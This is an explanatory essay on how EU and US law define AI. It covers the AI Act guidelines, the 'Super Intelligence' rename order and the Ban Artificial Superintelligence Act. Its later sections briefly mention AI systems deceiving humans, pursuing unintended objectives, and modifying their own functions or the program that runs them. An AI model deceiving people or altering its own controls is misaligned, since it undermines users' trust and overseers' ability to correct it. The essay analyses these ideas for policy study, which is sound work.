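5. It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
6. Its outputs are things such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. Those outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment.

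None of the seven requires a system to think, behave or perform like a person, and the definition does not mention intelligence. It resembles Russell and Norvig's description of an agent, with input in place of percepts and outputs in place of actions, but it does not require the system to be rational or to achieve its objectives well. This is sensible in a law. Schuett points out that a definition based on success would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, even though regulators should worry about such a car.

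The first element is also neutral between biology and computer science. A computer made of living cells could count as a machine, and a program could count whether or not its design came from the study of brains. The third element is much looser than Wang's definition, which requires a system to keep adapting. Under the AI Act, an image classifier that stops learning when training ends can still be AI.

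Ordinary software can meet most of these elements, so it is mainly inference that distinguishes AI systems. The European Commission's *Recital 12*, the official recital on this definition, calls the capability to infer a key characteristic of AI systems. It excludes systems that use rules "defined solely by natural persons" (human beings) to carry out operations automatically. It also lists two groups of techniques that make inference possible: machine learning, and approaches based on logic and knowledge. These were the first two groups in the 2021 annex.

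The Commission's guidelines interpret "infers how to generate outputs" as referring mainly to how developers build a system, while the OECD explains nearly the same words as referring to how a finished system processes its input. The EU's classification therefore depends on where a system's rules came from as well as on what the system does.

### Four systems under the guidelines

The Commission approved the guidelines in draft on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July. They are not binding. The table applies them to four systems.

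| System | Is it AI under the guidelines? | How clear is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a fixed temperature setting | No | Clear, although the guidelines do not name thermostats |
| Linear regression | Apparently not | Disputed |
| Chess program with hand-written rules | No | Stated directly, but hard to reconcile with other examples |
| Large language model | Yes | Clear |

An electronic thermostat meets several elements of the definition, such as autonomy and having an objective. But it follows a rule that someone wrote, such as turning on the heating below 19 degrees. The European Commission excludes "basic data processing", in which a system follows fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. This exclusion solves the problem that thermostats posed for the 2018 definition. A thermostat that learned from data when a household usually comes home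 could count as AI, although the guidelines also exclude very simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's.

Under these definitions, whether a system counts as AI can depend more on where its rules came from than on what the rules are. If one thermostat learns to turn the heating on at six every evening, and an owner programs another to do the same, the two would behave identically, but only the first might count as AI.

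Large language models are the easiest systems to classify. The guidelines list models that learn to predict the next token as an example of machine learning, and also mention systems that use such models to generate content. AI agents built on large language models are similarly easy to classify. The AI Act does not define "agent", but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that an AI agent meets every element of Article 3(1), including the optional one, which it meets because it can accumulate memories and adjust to feedback.

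### Why regression is disputed

Linear regression fits a straight line to data. To predict the price of a flat from its floor area, for example, an analyst might choose the formula

price = *a* + *b* × area

and have a computer find the values of *a* and *b* that best match past sales. The analyst chose the form of the rule, while the data determined the numbers in it. The recital excludes rules that people alone define and includes systems that derive models from data, and regression does some of each.

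The guidelines' sentence on regression is confusing. It excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up and approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". The Commission reasons that these systems can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Poretschkin objects that Recital 12 defines the capacity to infer as going beyond basic data processing, so a system that can infer should not be excluded for failing to do so. Poretschkin also argues that people do not generally use regression to improve or speed up optimisation, so it is unclear whether the exclusion applies to regression itself.

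Poretschkin proposes grading systems by how much of a rule comes from data:

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A rule written entirely by people |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Linear or logistic regression |
| 2 | Which of several prepared formulas to use | Regression that selects its own variables |
| 3 | The structure of the rule | A decision tree |
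| 4 | The features that the rule uses as well | A deep neural network |

If the guidelines exclude regression, level 1 may be outside the definition, level 2 borderline, and levels 3 and 4 inside. But fitting a formula to data arguably derives a model from them, in which case the definition includes level 1 and every level above it. The scale covers only systems that learn, so it does not help classify expert systems or chess programs.

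The dispute affects credit scoring, which the AI Act lists as a high-risk use. Lenders often use logistic regression to produce a scorecard. In Poretschkin's example, an applicant who earns 8,000 a month gets 3 points for income but loses 13 for one payment that was 30 to 59 days late, a total of −10. An applicant who earns 2,500 gets −4 for income and 8 for having no such late payments, a total of 4. A clerk could add up these points by hand, but the total may still determine who gets a loan.

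Poretschkin built two realistic scoring procedures and found that looking at the regression alone was not enough to judge how much a procedure infers. Building one also involves dividing incomes into bands and choosing which facts about an applicant to use. The procedure infers more if software makes these choices from data than if experts make them. Two lenders could therefore use similar scorecards and have different legal duties, depending on how much of this work their staff did.

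### Chess and expert systems

The guidelines mention a chess program that uses minimax, a method that looks ahead on the assumption that both players choose their best moves, and scores positions with a hand-written formula. The Commission excludes it as a "classical heuristic" system because it can assess a position without having learned from data. The definition would therefore exclude the chess programs that Lighthill described in 1972 but include a modern engine that learned to assess positions from millions of games.

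Expert systems do not learn from data either, but the guidelines include them. One of their main examples of AI is an early medical program that contains the knowledge of several doctors and draws conclusions from a patient's symptoms. They also list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that enable inference, and minimax is a search method. They refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how those differ from the expert systems that count as AI.

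Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary by lawyers, found no obvious logic behind the examples. It traces the problem to Recital 12, which excludes systems based on rules that people define but includes those that reason from knowledge that people encode. Requiring a system to combine rules into conclusions that its developers did not write down would not separate the two as the examples do. It would explain why a medical expert system counts, but the chess program would count too, since it finds moves that its programmers never considered.

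The guidelines also suggest that many years of established use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing. This resembles the saying that people stop calling a method AI once it works. A method's age does not show how it works or how much harm it can do, although it may be a convenient sign that officials understand the method well.

Other critics, including the Irish Council for Civil Liberties in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), objected as soon as the guidelines appeared. Linklaters' *EU*, a law firm's commentary, agreed that they left a large grey area but doubted that this mattered much in practice. Most of the Act's duties apply to a few narrow categories of use, and the technology needed for those uses will often clearly be AI. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The grey area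 still matters to someone who has been refused a loan, because credit scoring is a high-risk use for which an old and simple method works well.

### Changes up to December 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the amendments did not settle these questions. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the wording of Article 3(1) did not change. The changes to the Act's other definitions included a longer explanation of "safety component" and new entries for small and medium-sized companies.

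In May 2026, the Commission also published draft guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *AI Act Update*). According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system must meet the definition in Article 3(1) before it can be high-risk under these guidelines, and not all software does. The duties for a listed use therefore apply only to systems that meet the definition.

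The European Commission has said it will update its guidelines on the definition as new questions arise. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. In June 2026, Poretschkin reported that practitioners and regulators were still unsure whether logistic regression was AI.

### Precision and adaptability

Before the AI Act was finished, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, published an analysis of such problems, *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022). It begins with a New York City task force created in 2017 to examine the city's use of automated decision systems. One city agency argued that the proposed definition might include spreadsheet formulas. After 18 months, the task force had narrowed its goal to defining which systems the city should oversee.

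O'Shaughnessy describes a trade-off between human-based definitions and technical ones that list what a system does. Technical definitions are more precise, which helps companies know their duties, but they can become outdated. The OECD's 2019 list of predictions, recommendations and decisions, for example, arguably left out systems that generate images or text. A definition based on tasks that normally require human intelligence would have covered these systems without revision, because people need intelligence to write and draw.

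The OECD had to revise its wording, which supports O'Shaughnessy's point about adaptability. The EU's experience gives less support to the claim about precision. Officials and companies cannot agree on whether the technical-sounding word "infers" covers one of the most familiar methods in statistics. The 2021 list of techniques was more precise, which made it obvious how much ordinary software it included. Human-based definitions have the same problem with breadth, as Minsky's does with the pocket calculator.

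A second trade-off is between covering only complex modern systems and also including older, simpler ones. A narrow law is easier to enforce, but simple methods can also do serious harm. In 2020, after the UK cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, regulators used an algorithm to work out grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. The algorithm relied on decades-old statistical methods, and protests over it led senior officials to resign. O'Shaughnessy therefore recommends starting with a broad scope and narrowing it only where enforcement requires it or where only complex systems cause the harm.

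A law could combine the two kinds of definition by using a broad, human-based one and letting specialised regulators write precise technical ones for particular problems. Regulators can usually change their rules faster than a parliament can change a law. This is a reasonable compromise if the regulators have enough staff and expertise, but companies would not know their duties until the regulators published the detailed rules.

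### Regulating uses and risks instead

Some laws and policies may not need a precise definition of AI. O'Shaughnessy cites a UNESCO document that focuses on the effects of AI systems and does not define the term precisely. Laws could also make people liable for particular kinds of harm, whatever technology causes them.

Schuett goes further and argues that lawmakers should not use the term AI to set the scope of a law. He says a legal definition should not include too much or too little, and should be precise, understandable, practical to apply and flexible enough to survive technical change. In his view, existing definitions of AI are flexible but fail the first three of these six requirements. He suggests defining the causes of a risk instead, which may be a technique, a use or a capability. For instance, a law could apply to police facial recognition systems built with supervised learning,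 in which a program learns from labelled examples.

None of these causes is enough by itself. A rule about reinforcement learning would cover game-playing programs, and a rule about machines that can move objects would cover vending machines. Combining a technique with a use makes a rule more precise, but it also lets companies avoid the rule by changing technique. For example, a lender subject to a rule about neural networks could go back to logistic regression.

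A rule based only on use would avoid this. If the AI Act's duties applied to any automated credit score, nobody would have to decide whether a scorecard infers, and applicants would have the same protection whichever method the lender chose. Such a rule would also cover a small lender with a simple spreadsheet, so lawmakers would have to decide whether that lender needs the same duties. They are better placed to judge harm to borrowers than to decide what inference means.

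Regulating by use works less well for systems with no particular use. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and Schuett expects that laws on artificial general intelligence would have to rely more on capabilities. He suggests that lawmakers could define one such capability, recursive self-improvement, as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". But that wording also describes a simple program that gets better at a game by playing it, so a definition of a dangerous capability can be too broad, as a definition of AI can.

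## United States law and the term "Super Intelligence"

The United States has no single legal definition of AI. A definition Congress passed in 2018 lists human-based and goal-based descriptions side by side. A second, in force since January 2021, is goal-based and borrows the OECD's 2019 wording. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call everything the second definition covers "Super Intelligence". Researchers use almost the same term for machines far more intelligent than people, and a bill in Congress would ban such machines.

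### The five-part list of 2018

The first definition is in section 238(g) of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act, the defence law for the 2019 fiscal year. Section 238 required the Defense Department to coordinate its work on AI, and subsection (g) lists five things that the term "includes".

| Part | What counts as AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A system that works in varying and unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learns from data | Autonomy or learning |
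| 2 | A system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action | Comparison with people |
| 3 | A system designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks | Comparison with people |
| 4 | A set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task | Technique |
| 5 | A system designed to act rationally, including a software agent or robot that achieves goals | Goals |

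The third and fifth parts follow Russell and Norvig's grid, covering human thinking, human behaviour and ideal behaviour, but not ideal thinking. The FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2017 bill with a similar list, gave passing the Turing test as an example of acting like a human. The 2018 law does not mention the test.

A system counts as AI if it fits any one part, so the list is broader than any definition in it and includes whatever each part covers by mistake. Read literally, the first part covers a thermostat, which works without oversight while the weather changes unpredictably. The third covers ELIZA, because its author designed it to imitate a psychotherapist, however badly it did so. The fifth covers a chess program with hand-written rules, although the European Commission's guidelines exclude it from the EU's definition.

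The words "designed to" make the developers' aim matter more than the result, so a system that works badly still counts, as it does under the EU's definition. But the wording makes the third part a strange place for neural networks. A network that forecasts electricity demand, for example, isn't designed to think or act like a human. It counts as AI under the first part, which covers systems that learn from data.

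The second part has a logical problem. If a machine solves a task by a method unlike a person's, as Deep Blue did with chess, the task evidently did not require human-like cognition. The second part makes more sense if it refers to tasks for which people need these abilities, as Minsky's definition does, but then it probably includes pocket calculators.

This breadth did little harm in section 238 itself, which mainly organised research and gave the secretary of defense a year to produce a definition for the department's own use. It mattered more when other policies borrowed the list. In March 2024, the White House's Office of Management and Budget used the list in memorandum M-24-10, which set safeguards for federal agencies' own use of AI, and had to add instructions for reading it. Under these instructions, no system was "too simple to qualify", whatever type of model it used, but a system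 that followed only human-defined rules did not count. This excludes the thermostat and the hand-written chess program, but seems to include logistic regression, whose status as AI is still disputed in the EU.

### The 2021 definition

Congress adopted the newer definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which GovInfo, the government's publishing site, dates to 1 January 2021. It is now section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. In the text that Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* reproduces, AI means a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for a given set of human-defined objectives. A second sentence describes how such systems work:

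1. They perceive real and virtual environments, using input from machines and people.
2. They turn these perceptions into models through automated analysis.
3. They use the models to formulate options for information or action.

The definition mentions people only as a source of objectives and input, and it does not require a system to resemble them. The three steps are similar to how the machine that Minsky proposed in 1955 would work.

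It is unclear whether the steps are a requirement or only a description. This affects whether a simple thermostat counts as artificial intelligence. It meets the definition's first sentence because it decides when to heat a real room for an objective that its owner set, but it builds no model.

| System | 2018 list | 2021 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a fixed setting | Yes, on a literal reading | Only if the three steps are not a requirement |
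| ELIZA | Yes, as a system designed to act like a human | Doubtful, since it builds almost no model of anything |
| Chess program with hand-written rules | Yes, as a system designed to act rationally | Probably, since it represents the board and compares moves |
| Large language model | Yes, as a neural network | Almost certainly |

The last answer is only "almost" certain because US law still uses the wording that the OECD replaced in 2023. That wording requires human-defined objectives and does not list content among the outputs. Both gaps are probably small, because the OECD thought its old list already covered content, and the US definition requires only that a system *can* work towards human-defined objectives. An AI agent that picks up an unintended objective still qualifies if it can also do what people ask.

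The same law defines machine learning as an application of AI in which systems improve from data or experience "without being explicitly programmed". A system therefore does not have to learn to count as AI. American officials avoid the EU's problem of deciding how much of a system's rules came from data, but the US definition covers more ordinary software than the EU's.

Presidents have used both definitions, sometimes in the same policy. President Biden's main order on AI, issued in October 2023, used the 2021 definition, but M-24-10, the guidance to agencies on carrying out part of that order, used the 2018 list. President Trump's order of January 2025, in the Federal Register (2025), also used the 2021 definition.

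### The argument for a new name

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order argues that today's technologies far exceed what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's central claim that the most advanced systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence".

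This describes the systems fairly but explains the old name, "artificial intelligence", poorly. The Dartmouth proposal conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, not just discrete aspects of it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, the White House added in a fact sheet that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking. McCarthy, who used the name in 1955, did not think AI was mainly about copying people.

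Trump had given a simpler reason at the United Nations a week earlier. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports his complaint that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". The word can mean that, as in an artificial flower, which is not a flower. But McCarthy's definition uses it as in artificial light, which is real light, so that artificial intelligence is real intelligence made by people.

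The new name also compares machines with people. It suggests that machines surpass us, whereas the White House read the old name as suggesting that they copy us. Trump had asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", neither of which is neutral about how machines compare with humans. Stanciuc reports that "super intelligence" got 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

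### A new name with the same legal scope

The order directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in its correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. It also states that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms in any applicable setting, as quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page on an independent site. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*.

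The order defines "Super Intelligence" by referring to section 9401(3), which defines "artificial intelligence", the term that the executive branch is supposed not to acknowledge. The new term therefore covers the same systems as the old one, including spam filters and possibly thermostats.

Because the order borrows the existing definition, it does not change which systems any law covers. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey describes the immediate change as linguistic. But Langer and colleagues found that names can affect what people believe. They did not test "super intelligence", but if that name raises expectations further, it will mislead people most about the simplest systems.

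The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and any changes to the statutory definition of AI. Inside the Suits put the deadline at 28 November. Kratsios does not appear to have published a proposal by early December, and on 6 December Giella still defined the term using the borrowed definition. The order requires Kratsios to send his proposal to the president, so there may be one that the public has not seen. A proposal would have no legal force until Congress passed it.

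Writing the definition will be harder than borrowing one. If it covers only systems that surpass people, replacing the current definition of AI with it would remove ordinary systems from the laws that use the current one. If it keeps the current scope, the word "super" will not fit most of the systems it covers. Wiley expects the proposal to build on a speech that Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September about economic growth, competitiveness, model testing and cybersecurity. These policy aims give little indication of which systems the definition should include.

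### Mixed usage and California's order

Agencies have mostly complied, according to Giella, but not consistently. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the global AI supply chain, calls it a flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects listed for its Office of Science have "AI" in their descriptions. One project is called AXIS, short for "AI-extended Interfacial Separations", so replacing "AI" in its name would change the acronym.

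Some of this is only delay, since the order gave agencies no date for switching. On 2 October, Inside the Suits found 45 uses of "AI" on the government site AI.gov and none of "Super Intelligence". By 29 October, the site was titled SI.gov and did not use "AI" at all. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that an internal cable extended the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles but kept the old wording in legal language and historical records. The White House's fact sheet on the order is less consistent about earlier documents. It refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the change of name, but leaves "America's AI Action Plan" under its original title. Anyone searching for older policies now has to try both terms because of this inconsistency.

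California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep calling the technology artificial intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Newsom Fires Back at Trump's AI Rebrand* (2026). Giella writes that this directly contradicts Trump's order, but the two don't conflict in law because Trump's applies to the federal executive branch and Newsom's to California's agencies.

The difficulty is for people who deal with both governments. Dickey, a lawyer who advises on data privacy and AI, notes that organisations may read about SI in federal documents while state laws, contracts and their own policies refer to AI. The two terms may mean the same systems in some settings but not in all. Suppose a company sells scheduling software to a federal hospital, which asks which of its products use SI, and to a Californian hospital, which asks which use AI. If both questions rely on the definition in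 section 9401(3), the answers should be identical. If the Californian contract relies on a different definition, the answers may differ, and nobody can tell from the names alone whether they will.

The order does not bind Congress. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model close to or past "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu's usage is much closer to the researchers' meaning than to the president's.

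### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Six days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which uses "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense. The bill has not become law. According to Roll Call, it would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules.

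The first part of the ban compares systems with humans, so its scope depends on which people and how many domains it refers to. Genewein and colleagues use large groups of experts as the standard. On a looser reading, a model might qualify by outperforming most people at many tasks, which current models already do. The second part depends on how dangerous a system is, regardless of its general intelligence, so a program with a single ability, such as designing viruses, might qualify if it were good enough. Nobody could test for this danger directly, so regulators would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

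That is presumably why the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists three: the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Unlike OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity, which is a number, the bill requires someone to decide whether a system has these traits, each of which can be read broadly or narrowly.

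| Trait | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to design weapons | Explaining any of the relevant science | Giving a measurable advantage over textbooks and a search engine |
| Deceiving humans | Making someone believe something false, even on instruction | Misleading its own users or developers against their wishes |
| Modifying its own functions | Changing notes or software that affect what it does next | Changing its own trained network without approval |

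OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a current model, would have all three traits on the broad readings. It can explain a good deal of chemistry and biology. Older OpenAI models persuaded people they were human when told to, and there is no reason to think newer ones have lost this ability. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the notes Astra keeps affect its later moves. An agent that writes software can also edit the program that runs it, if given access.

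The narrow readings are much harder to apply. To measure help with weapons, researchers would have to compare people who had the model with similar people who did not, and the result would depend on what the second group could find without it. A test for deception would need to distinguish a lie from a mistake. The model's trained network normally stays fixed while people use it, so the third trait would depend on whether the model could retrain itself if it had the means.

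The broad reading of deception includes far more than advanced AI, since even ELIZA convinced some interrogators that it was human. A system that learns a game by adjusting its own strategy also arguably modifies its own functions. The 2018 list, where meeting any one part was enough, has the same faults, but here they would determine what the law bans rather than what a department coordinates.

The magazine Reason made a similar criticism in November 2026, in an article headlined *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The criticism is strong if the traits have their ordinary meanings, but how far it applies in practice would depend on how narrowly the law and the new department's rules defined them.

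The sponsors argue that companies should not build more advanced systems while their own leaders admit to losing control. Sanders compared the possible harm to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic. Casar argued that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance of risk. He also argued that the bill would not pause all AI, and he hoped the technology would still lead to medical breakthroughs.

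A ban that took effect only once a superintelligence existed might come too late, so a sponsor could accept that it would cover some existing systems. If a current model can help someone build a biological weapon, it is dangerous whether or not it is superintelligent. That is a good reason to restrict that ability, but a weaker reason to ban any system that can deceive a person. Restricting the ability would also conflict to some extent with Casar's hope for medicine, because the knowledge of viruses needed to help design a vaccine may include much of what a weapon designer needs.

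Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. By November, Casar was saying that a priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. Such a ban would avoid the question of how far a machine exceeds people, but Schuett's attempt to define recursive self-improvement shows that even this capability is hard to separate from ordinary learning.

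### One term for all AI and for a banned kind

The term now has two meanings in Washington. In the order, Super Intelligence includes nearly every AI system, however well it performs its task, while in the bill, superintelligence is a kind of AI that should not exist. Someone can consistently support the first and want to ban the second, but a short statement may not show which one the speaker means. On 6 November, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". Under the order's definition, this could be support for nearly any AI system, including spam filters, but a reader who knows only the research term would take it as support for machines that far exceed people.

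Trump uses "Super Intelligence" both as a name for the technology and as a description of how capable it is. In December, he called the new term "much more accurate" and added that the technology might sometimes be "too super". The second remark makes sense only if "super" describes a system's capability, and it would not apply to a simple system such as a spam filter.

Spelling doesn't reliably distinguish the order's term from the technology industry's, although it is supposed to. The order uses two capitalised words and the industry usually writes one, but the difference disappears in speech, and writers already ignore it. Both Giella's article and the summary of Dickey's spell the order's term as one word. An opinion poll on banning superintelligence would have the same problem as earlier surveys about AI, because some people might think the question covered all AI.

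Courts would have less trouble, because they would apply the bill's own definition if it passed. If an agency called its spam filter SI, that would not make the filter illegal. The risk of confusion would be greater if Congress also enacted Kratsios's definition, because two laws would then define nearly identical terms differently. American law already has two definitions of AI, and this works tolerably well as long as each document specifies which one it uses. A contract that promised only to "comply with federal rules on superintelligence" would not specify which definition applied.

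The confusion might be worst in diplomacy. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligent AI, and Sanders has urged Trump to seek limits with Xi Jinping, China's president. But the State Department has told its staff to call all AI "super intelligence". Its negotiators would have to explain to their Chinese counterparts that they wanted to ban only a small part of the technology their government promotes as "Super Intelligence".
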